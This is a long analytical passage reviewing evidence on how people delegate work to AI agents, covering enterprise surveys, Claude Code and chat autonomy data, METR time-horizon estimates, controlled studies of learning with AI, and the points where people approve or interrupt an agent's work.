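Many companies also build their own agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had done this and a survey of the builders of 86 agents in full or pilot use, both conducted between April and November 2025. In the survey, 48% of respondents said their agents served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with more than one answer allowed. Finance is therefore almost as common as technology when each agent counts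 once, though it produces only a few percent of the tool calls on Anthropic's API.

Most of these agents had little freedom. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the builders had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment:

1. It looks up the patient's coverage.
2. It reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary.
3. It identifies risks in the application.

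The agent completes each step by itself but can't choose different steps. Among the surveyed agents, 68% ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. 74% of respondents relied on people to check the output, although only 31 answered that question.

A limit of ten steps is close to the average for Claude Code, which takes about ten actions per prompt. But Claude Code can continue for a hundred actions when a task needs it, and most of these agents cannot. The only case-study agent with complete freedom to explore maintained infrastructure, working in an isolated environment where automated checks tested its changes.

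Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, and models have improved considerably since the survey closed. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found in a separate survey of technical leaders in late 2025 that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed teams or ran from end to end. The insurance agent would also count as multi-stage, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of how closely people supervised the work.

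### Handing over whole processes

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), all were US customers, ranging from trucking companies to hedge funds, and Anthropic chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy. Some companies automated processes from the top down, while others left employees to experiment. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around the AI.

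Law firms are one example in Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the study. Claude can now draft some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write and learn from. Firms responded by designing a new process in which junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together, so that the juniors still develop judgement.

Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two had cut jobs because of automation. Nine had reduced outside contracting for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. It makes sense that contractors would be affected early, because a company that outsources a task has already had to describe it and decide what counts as finished, and an agent needs much the same instructions.

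Employees who experiment with AI on their own make it harder to separate software development from other work. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, used Claude to build a program that monitors filtration rates, and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. A classifier that sorts projects by the type of work would count this one as software, even though the inspector works in chemical production. Non-developers also use Codex in growing numbers.

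Someone also has to maintain such programs. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard this way but decided against it after working out the costs.

### Why code may be easier to delegate

The main proposed explanation for software's lead is that code is easy to check. A programmer can run it, test it and compare it with the previous version before anyone depends on it. Anthropic argues that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take considerable effort and sometimes the same expertise as doing it. Johnston and colleagues likewise describe software as "comparatively easy to verify".

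A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let T be the time a person needs to do a task, V the time needed to check the agent's version, and p the chance that the agent gets it right. If the person redoes the whole task whenever the check fails, delegating takes this long on average:

V + (1 − p)T

Delegating saves time only if V is less than pT. The table assumes that the task takes a person 60 minutes.

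| Task | Chance the agent is right | Time to check | Average time when delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with good tests | 80% | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Unusual contract | 80% | 50 minutes | 62 minutes |
| The same contract, better model | 95% | 50 minutes | 53 minutes |
| The same contract, faster checking | 80% | 25 minutes | 37 minutes |

For the contract, halving the checking time saves much more than a large improvement in the model does. A lawyer who trusts the better model could check less, but would then miss some of its mistakes.

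The calculation leaves out the consequences of those missed mistakes. Mistakes may also take longer to notice outside software development. Pan and colleagues found that people building AI agents for insurance sometimes learned about errors only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. According to Huxiu's account of Anthropic's interviews, a chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions, which rerunning the spreadsheet would not have revealed.

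However, the argument applies to tasks rather than whole industries. Code can pass every test and still have a security flaw or do something the customer never asked for. Much office work is easy to check, such as a meeting reminder or accounts that should match a bank statement. The popularity of routine business tasks in Cowork fits this explanation, but people in almost every job have such tasks, so they would probably be common even if ease of checking made no difference.

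Software development also suits agents because programmers built the first ones and tried them on their own work, which is mostly text on a computer that an agent can open. In the survey of technical leaders in Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), the main obstacles to using agents were connecting them to existing systems (46%), access to good data (42%) and managing the change (39%). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports that 71% of executives at large companies named organisational readiness as the main limit on AI performance, and only 11% named the technology. These answers suggest that the difficulty of checking agents' work is not the only obstacle, though executives with nobody available to review that work might well call that a lack of readiness.

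### Legal, sales and management work

If people delegate less when work is hard to check, agents should spread more slowly in law and management than in sales, where a draft email takes seconds to read and a clumsy one rarely does much damage. The available evidence does not allow a proper test of this prediction, because no public data tracks agent use in these fields across the economy over time. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, also notes that most research covers American platforms.

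Sales fits the prediction. People whom Yang and colleagues classified as marketing and sales workers made up 7.2% of Comet's users but sent 10.5% of the agentic requests. Healthcare workers made up 4.9% of users and sent 3.3%. More than half of all agentic requests were personal, though, so some of the sales workers' requests may have been unrelated to their jobs.

Lawyers at AI companies have evidently used agents even though legal work is difficult to check. OpenAI's legal team was among the departments that moved most of their AI use to Codex within a month. Wilmers and colleagues report that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company processed more contracts and closed more sales per representative. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, so the increase does not come only from hiring more productive staff. Processing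 more contracts does not mean, however, that staff reviewed them equally well.

The prediction and the evidence are hardest to compare for management, because managers delegate many tasks that are not management. Anthropic reports that managers made up 23% of respondents to its survey of Claude users, but that management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. A manager who has an agent prepare the figures for a budget meeting can check them the same afternoon, but may need a year to find out whether cutting a team's budget was a mistake.

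## How much of the shift comes from products, models and the mix of users

The delegated share of AI use can rise because people hand over more work in a product they already use, or because they move to products built for delegation, such as coding agents. It can also rise because new users or different tasks change the mix, even if nobody handles a given task differently. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

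### Splitting a rise into its causes

Suppose people have only two products, a chat app and an agent. Let s be the agent's share of all sessions, c the delegated share of chats and a the delegated share of agent sessions. The delegated share of all sessions, D, is:

D = (1 − s)c + sa

If people delegate in 45% of chats and 90% of agent sessions, and agents account for 10% of sessions, the overall delegation share D is 49.5%. If agents grow to 30% of sessions, D rises to 58.5%, even though the delegation rate within each product stays the same.

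Now suppose the delegated share of chats also rises, from 45% to 50%. D then reaches 62%, a rise of 12.5 points. The formula below divides that rise between its causes. Δ means the change in a quantity, and a bar means the average of its starting and final values.

ΔD = Δs(ā − c̄) + (1 − s̄)Δc + s̄Δa

| Cause | Calculation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Move from chat to agents | 0.2 × (90 − 47.5) | 8.5 |
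| More delegation in chats | 0.8 × 5 | 4 |
| More delegation in agent sessions | 0.2 × 0 | 0 |

The four points from chat may still not mean that anyone changed their habits. If newcomers delegate in 55% of their chats and established users in 40%, the overall rate rises from 45% to 50% when newcomers' share of chats grows from one-third to two-thirds. To detect this, a researcher would also have to split each product's sessions by type of user.

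The 8.5 points are ambiguous too. A programmer who stops pasting code into a chat and gives the job to an agent is delegating more. But the agent share can also rise without anyone giving up chat. If 90 chats and 10 agent sessions become 90 chats and 39 agent sessions, the agent share rises from 10% to about 30%, and the 29 new sessions could all come from people who never used the chat app.

No company publishes the figures needed to do this calculation for all its products, but Anthropic's data give a sense of scale. The automation share in chat rose from 41% to 44% over 14 months, while an early Anthropic study found a share of 79% in Claude Code. At 44% and 79%, moving ten in every hundred sessions from chat to Claude Code would add about 3.5 points to the overall share, more than the entire net change within chat. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods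 and classifiers, but the move to agents probably explains more of the rise than changing habits within chat do.

### The same kinds of output in different products

The June 2026 Economic Index has the best direct comparison between products. On the five-point scale for how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork combined. It scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points.

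Some of this gap arises because people make different things in each product. Translations and calculations leave Claude little to decide, while apps, games and presentations leave it a lot, so a product that people use to build apps will have a higher average. Anthropic found that this difference in the mix of outputs accounted for 0.12 points of the gap. The other 0.25 points, about two-thirds of the gap, came from people leaving more decisions to Claude when they made the same kind of output.

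Blog posts took a median of 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code. They are the clearest example of a difference between products because people made similar requests in both places.

The gap of 0.37 points on a five-point scale is about 12 times the rise in chat's average autonomy between November 2025 and February 2026. The gap may understate the difference between chat and agents, because the group that includes chat also includes Cowork, an agent that probably raises the group's average.

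Claude Code users also tend to use stronger models. Opus, the more capable of Anthropic's two main model families at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations with the Sonnet family, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The other 0.11 points of the gap don't reliably measure the effect of Opus, since people may choose Opus and Sonnet for different tasks.

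Better models may still have mattered a lot to the shift since 2024. The Sonnet models in this comparison could already carry out long tasks, so the product could make a difference. With a 2023 model in Claude Code, people would almost certainly have had to step in far more often.

### Why self-selection limits the comparison

People choose which product to use, so the gap may partly reflect who uses each one. Someone who opens Claude Code to write a blog post is probably used to giving an agent detailed instructions, and may keep notes and earlier posts in a folder that Claude can read. That person might have needed only two or three rounds in chat as well. The kind of blog post may also differ between products. A summary of a software update needs less revision than a personal essay, and is more likely to come from someone who already has Claude Code open.

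A product's average automation share depends partly on who uses it, because groups of users delegate to different degrees. In Anthropic's survey, after accounting for occupation, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, and their share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 points lower. Women made up only 12% of the sample. They may delegate less because they use Claude Code less, or they may choose chat because they prefer to work in several rounds. Anthropic has also found that people in lower-income countries tend to use Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for their tasks.

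The mix of tasks can change within a week too. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends.

Randomly assigning people to products would remove the problem of self-selection. Researchers could give everyone the same task and model, assign half to a chat app and half to an agent, and compare how much each group delegated to the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot that used this kind of design to compare two models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared participants' results, not how much they delegated,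 but a version that varied the product could measure both.

OpenAI pushed its legal and recruiting staff to move to Codex. This was somewhat closer to an experiment on the effect of products, because the employees did not switch entirely by their own choice. But the only outcome measured was which product they used.

### The claim of a "deployment overhang"

If the same model gets more autonomy in one product than in another, people may be giving models less autonomy than the models can handle. Anthropic argued this in its February 2026 autonomy study and called the gap a "deployment overhang".

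The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly across model releases in late 2025. Anthropic argues that if capability alone determined how long Claude worked, each new model should have caused a sharp jump. The gradual rise suggests that heavy users were learning to trust Claude, trying more ambitious tasks and benefiting from product improvements. If so, the models could presumably have handled some of those longer jobs earlier.

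Better models could also produce a gradual rise, because users take time to switch to a new model and find out what it can do. Cursor's customers, for example, didn't start sending more complex requests until four to six weeks after better models arrived.

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the doubling is less certain than the fall in interventions.

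These results don't necessarily show unused capability. Anthropic released better models during those months, and a better model would succeed more often and need less help. People may therefore have reduced their help only as quickly as the models improved. A more direct test would be to rerun tasks in which people had intervened, this time without their help. If the model did just as well, the interventions were unnecessary.

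### What METR's time horizon measures

Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of what models can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
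2. The agent attempts each task six times. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have results that a program can score.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

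P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

With a 50% horizon of five hours and k set to 1 for simplicity, the agent has an 83% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a five-hour task and 20% for a 20-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only 1.25 hours, so someone who needs reliable results can delegate only tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

| Model | When METR added the estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
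| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Nearly 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | About a human work week |

Cotra, who works at METR, gives the Opus 4.6 figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The work-week figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

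Long horizons are hard to measure because few people have time to attempt week-long test tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human times for them are estimates.

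The errors could make the estimated horizons too high or too low. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range from no change to a 60% reduction. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

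Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder to achieve than others, even if the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Comparing the horizon with how people use agents

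In its February study, Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns, which was about 42 minutes. The difference may not reflect unused capability, because the five hours are the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes are the time Claude ran. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, roughly the length of the 99.9th percentile turn.

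Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but in the main text it concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

METR's agents also work under different conditions. Their tasks are self-contained, with nobody to consult and nothing at stake, whereas a Claude Code turn ends whenever Claude asks a question or the user interrupts. A 50% chance of success is a useful midpoint for measurement, but few people would delegate five hours of important work at those odds. Many requests are also small. Moving a button doesn't take five hours of autonomous work, so the short median turn is little evidence of what the model could have done.

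OpenAI's estimates of the size of Codex requests are more comparable to METR's horizon, because both measure tasks by how long they would take a person. In May 2026, a quarter of sampled personal users requested a task estimated to take a person more than eight hours, which is not far below the length at which Opus 4.6 would fail half the time. Most requests were much smaller, so an overhang could still exist for everyday work.

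Newer evidence from real workplaces gives more reason for caution. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google, shorter than the 12 minutes at OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

METR's latest tests show similar results for work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models did make some progress on this task. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar".

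Many of these models are newer and stronger than those in Anthropic's February study. If even they fall short on whole pieces of professional work, the case for an overhang is strongest in programming tasks with good tests, where a person can let an agent run and catch most mistakes afterwards. A manager who keeps correcting an agent's draft strategy may be making good use of what the model can do.

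## Whether heavier users delegate more or collaborate more

Anthropic's data seem to give mixed evidence on whether heavier users delegate more. Delegation is less common in countries with more Claude use per person and among long-standing users of the chat app. In Claude Code, however, experienced users more often let Claude act without asking permission, and people who know a task well get more work out of each instruction.

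These findings compare different groups and measure delegation in different ways, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Groups compared | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with more and less use per person | Chat | The automation share is lower where use is higher |
| People who signed up at least six months ago and newer users | Chat | Long-standing users have fewer directive conversations |
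| People with many past sessions and new users | Claude Code | Experienced users auto-approve more sessions |
| Sessions by people with more and less expertise in the task | Claude Code | Claude does more per prompt for experts |

Only the auto-approval comparison ranks people by how much they have used a product. Account age and task expertise don't measure use, since someone who signed up for chat two years ago may open it once a month, and an expert in a task may be trying Claude Code for the first time.

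### Countries with more use per person

Appel and colleagues measured use per person with an index that divides a country's share of Claude.ai conversations by its share of the working-age population. A country with an index of 1 uses Claude as much as expected for its working-age population. In August 2025, the index was 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India.

People delegate some kinds of work more than others, so the mix of tasks could explain some of the difference in delegation. Coding made up over half of use in India but about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues therefore calculated the automation share each country would have if its users delegated each task at the worldwide rate. For example, if a country's conversations were 60% coding and 40% writing, and the worldwide automation shares for those tasks were 55% and 40%, its expected share would be 49%.

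After adjusting for this expected share, Anthropic found that automation fell by about 3.1 percentage points for each extra unit of the index. Two countries with the same expected share, but as far apart in use as the United States and India, would differ by about ten points. In the November 2025 data, it again found less automation in countries with more use per person, but the relationship was not significant among US states.

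The adjustment depends on broad task categories, so two countries with the same mix of categories may use Claude for quite different work. A conversation about debugging, for example, can involve one small error or a whole codebase.

Readers can also easily mistake a result about countries for a result about people. In the invented example below, Countries A and B have equal working-age populations and 100 Claude users each.

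| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Light users, with 2 conversations a week | 90 people, who delegate 50% | 50 people, who delegate 30% |
| Heavy users, with 10 conversations a week | 10 people, who delegate 60% | 50 people, who delegate 40% |
| Total conversations a week | 280 | 600 |
| Delegated conversations | 150 (54%) | 230 (38%) |

Heavy users delegate more than light users in both countries. But people in Country B use Claude more than twice as much as people in Country A and delegate a smaller share of their conversations. A country-wide factor could explain this, such as tight limits on free accounts that encouraged people in Country A to ask for a finished result in one message. A researcher who pooled all 200 people without recording their country would find that light and heavy users both delegate about 43% of their conversations.

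The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them. In Anthropic's November data, one pattern changed with the size of the group. Across countries, conversations succeeded less often where people's prompts took more education to understand. Across US states, they succeeded more often, but this relationship disappeared after Anthropic adjusted for other factors.

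### Long-standing and new users of chat

For its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared individual users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. According to PPC Land, the longer-standing users' conversations were 8.7 percentage points less likely to be directive, 3.6 points more likely to involve task iteration and 3.4 points more likely to involve learning. Appel and colleagues had previously speculated that the early adopters in each country might delegate more. Anthropic acknowledged that the new data counted against its earlier idea that experienced users would automate more.

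Long-standing users also seemed to get better results. Claude judged 73.1% of their conversations successful, compared with 66.7% for newer users. In a separate statistical model, the gap was about 5 points before any adjustment, about 3 when comparing people who brought the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for AI model, country and type of use. Anthropic reports that the results were similar however it defined a long-standing user.

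The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* takes this as evidence that people get better with practice. That is plausible, but Anthropic compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people over time. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would leave them out of the long-standing group.

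A simple calculation shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose 100 people join, and half of them succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 58%. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average is 66.5%. If 40 people from the less successful half give up within six months, the average among those who remain is 72%. That increase is close to the real difference, though nobody in the example has improved.

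The gap in directive use is harder to interpret than the gap in success because the 8.7-point difference is not adjusted for task. Newcomers were more likely to ask for things like haikus, which means delegating a complete but very small task. The newer group probably also included many people who were just trying Claude out after the Super Bowl advertising.

The comparison also covers only chat. A programmer who used to have 100 chats a month, 40 of them directive, might now have 60 chats and 40 Claude Code sessions. If 18 of the chats and 32 of the Claude Code sessions are directive, the directive share has fallen from 40% to 30% in chat but risen to 50% overall. Anthropic found that coding was moving out of chat, so some experienced users may look more collaborative in chat because they delegate elsewhere.

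### Experience and expertise in Claude Code

The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they are still paying attention. Auto-approval is becoming a less useful sign of experience because newcomers on several plans now have fewer approvals to click through, according to *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

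Experience with Claude is different from expertise in a task. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code used a model to rate the person's expertise in each session on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The ratings depended on how precisely people worded their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language could count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if the task was to reconcile accounts.

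| | Novice sessions | Expert sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | About 5 | About 12 |
| Claude's output per prompt | About 600 words | About 3,200 words |
| Verified success | 15% | About twice as high |

Anthropic found this gap in output and actions within every kind of work and at every level of task value, but much of the raw difference seems to come from experts bringing different work. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the person's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% before adjustment.

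Users can get more work from each instruction without giving up control. Suppose a novice asks Claude to "make these two spreadsheets match". An accountant with the same problem might tell Claude to match payments by invoice number, allow two days' difference between dates, and list any gap over £50 for review. The accountant might also ask Claude to test the result on last March's accounts, which are known to be correct. Claude takes more actions for the accountant than for the novice, but the accountant has also made more of the decisions about what to do and how to judge the result.

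This fits the general pattern in Claude Code, where people make most of the planning decisions and Claude makes most of the execution decisions. A count of directive conversations can also be misleading, because both requests could count as directive if Claude completed them in one go, even though only the accountant gave Claude enough information to do the job properly.

### Why expert sessions succeed more often

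A session counts as a verified success if the person was judged to have achieved their goal and the session contains at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the request, or the person's explicit confirmation. Sessions at the intermediate level or above met this standard 28% to 33% of the time, so most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. This suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit.

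Expertise also mattered when something went wrong, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. In these sessions, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up without getting any code in 19% of theirs, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts may do better partly because they know how to get a struggling agent back on track.

A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which counts as verification.

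The same problem affects the comparison of experts and novices. Asking Claude to run tests may raise a person's expertise rating, and the passing tests then also count as proof of success. The model also rates expertise from the whole session, so someone whose task went smoothly may look more expert than someone who had to ask for help. Anthropic's adjustments for the type of task make it more likely that knowledge of the subject really helps, but they do not remove this overlap, so the twofold difference may overstate how much it helps.

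### What heavy delegators expect from AI

Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and later linked it to their sessions, which makes it possible to group people by how much they delegate, whichever product they use. Anthropic compared the automation shares of about 9,700 users with their expectations for the next year. It asked whether AI would have a positive effect on their pay, job security, ability to find a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. Heavier delegators were more optimistic about all six, and the differences were largest for pay and finding a new job.

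People who delegated more were also more likely to think that AI had made their skills more valuable. Among all respondents, 57% thought so, and 68% reported learning more with AI. The share who reported learning more was roughly the same whether people delegated a lot or a little, which seems to contradict the common worry that people who hand over whole tasks stop learning.

But the survey didn't test anyone's skills. A developer could truthfully report learning about new tools and still get worse at finding errors without help. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can also fade while the market value of the work rises. If an agent lets a designer finish twice as many websites, the designer may reasonably expect better pay even after forgetting how to write some of the code.

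The roughly flat line for learning is also limited reassurance, because it shows only that similar proportions of people reported some improvement, not how much each person learned. Every respondent was a Claude user, so the data don't compare delegators with people who worked without AI.

Self-selection could explain the optimism. People who like AI are probably more willing both to delegate to it and to answer a survey about it. Anthropic found that the results barely changed after adjusting for how long people had used Claude.ai, which it treats as a rough indicator of enthusiasm. This check is weak because, in chat, long-standing users delegate less than newcomers, and someone who joined last month may be extremely enthusiastic.

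The causation may also run the other way. A person with a secure job and sought-after skills may feel free to hand over routine tasks, while someone worried about being replaced may want to keep doing them. A follow-up survey could at least check whether the heavier delegators' pay and job prospects did improve.

### Controlled studies of learning with AI

Experiments that test people without AI are less encouraging. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. They randomly assigned 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz.

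Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though some accounts describe this as a 17% drop. The largest gap was on debugging questions. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

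Scores seemed to depend heavily on how developers used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate their code scored below 40%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who delegated may have been less interested in the library or found the tasks harder, and might have scored poorly anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, makes the same distinction between the trial's randomised result and its comparison of styles.

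*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other experiments, including trials by Bastani and colleagues, Barcaui, Liu and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar and colleagues. Their results range from clear losses to clear gains. Several are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A drop of 0.42 standard deviations would move a participant from the middle of the group to about the 34th percentile.

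| Trial | Participants | Help from AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school students learning maths | A tutor based on GPT-4 with no special limits | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | A version that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss |
| Barcaui | 120 people | Unrestricted use of a chatbot | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days |
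| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people across several trials | An assistant that could give solutions or hints | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | An assistant to use as they wished | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people practising empathic communication | Evaluation and guidance on their own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

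In the maths trial, the unrestricted tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but they later did worse on their own, so good work produced with AI is poor evidence of learning. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, so protecting students from the later loss did not require giving up the immediate benefit.

The results are consistent with the idea that people learn less when AI does the part of the work they are trying to learn. Liu and colleagues found the losses mainly among people who asked AI for solutions. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, people who used AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access. But in both trials, people again chose how to use AI. Fan notes that three of the experiments she reviewed randomised the kind of help on offer, but none randomised how much of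 the thinking people did themselves.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a more recent experiment with logic puzzles, has a similar limitation. People who had asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute by themselves, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Their performance with AI also overstated how well they would do without it. If people judge their own progress by how well they do with AI, some of the survey's respondents may believe they are learning more than they are.

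### How far the experiments apply to experienced users

Most of these experiments tested people who were learning something new, over periods from less than an hour to a few months. They don't show whether a developer with ten years of experience who delegates routine scripts would lose little or slowly get out of practice.

The experiments are more relevant to people who delegate before they know a subject. Fan cites an Anthropic study of 574,740 student conversations, nearly half of which were requests for a result with minimal engagement. Some of those students may have been delegating the exercises that were supposed to teach them. In the Claude Code data, people with a working knowledge of a subject got much more out of the agent than novices did, so someone who delegates too early might end up less able to delegate well later.

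No study has yet followed this process from start to finish. Usage records show what people ask for but not what they can do alone, and most of the experiments are too small or too short to show how months of ordinary use affect people. Fan proposes linking volunteers' usage records to tests they complete without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. For coding agents, researchers could test developers' debugging before and after several months of use, and compare those who were given finished code with those who had to attempt a solution first.

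## From approving each action to monitoring and interrupting

After delegating a task, a person can still agree on a plan, approve risky steps or stop the agent partway through. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary, though the data also fit less reassuring interpretations. Software also now answers many of the permission requests that people used to answer.

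### Where a person can step in

Suppose a school secretary asks an agent to move sports day to 19 June and tell the parents. The secretary can influence the work at six points.

| Point | What happens |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The secretary gives the new date and asks for a short, friendly email |
| Agreeing a plan | The agent proposes to change the calendar, rebook the field and email 400 parents. The secretary removes the booking, which a colleague has already made |
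| Granting permissions | The secretary lets the agent edit the calendar freely but makes it ask before sending email |
| Approving a single action | The agent shows the finished email, and the secretary approves it |
| Answering a question | The agent asks whether the reserve date for rain should move too |
| Interrupting | The secretary notices the agent changing other events and stops it |

A wrong date in the plan takes seconds to correct, but correcting it after the email has gone out means writing to 400 parents again. Claude Code users seem to take plans seriously. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some interruptions are therefore decisions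 about a plan, made before the agent has changed anything.

In another study, which covered 11,579 sessions in code editors, Tang and colleagues found that developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they worked. Approval can also involve more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can either ask the user to confirm an action or hand back control so that the user can change its details.

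People often don't step in at all after giving a cloud agent a task. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests written by Copilot and found no human intervention in 58% of them. When developers did intervene, the median was two rounds of feedback and further work. The agent's run after the first intervention was 8.4 minutes shorter than its original run, probably because a correction is usually a smaller job.

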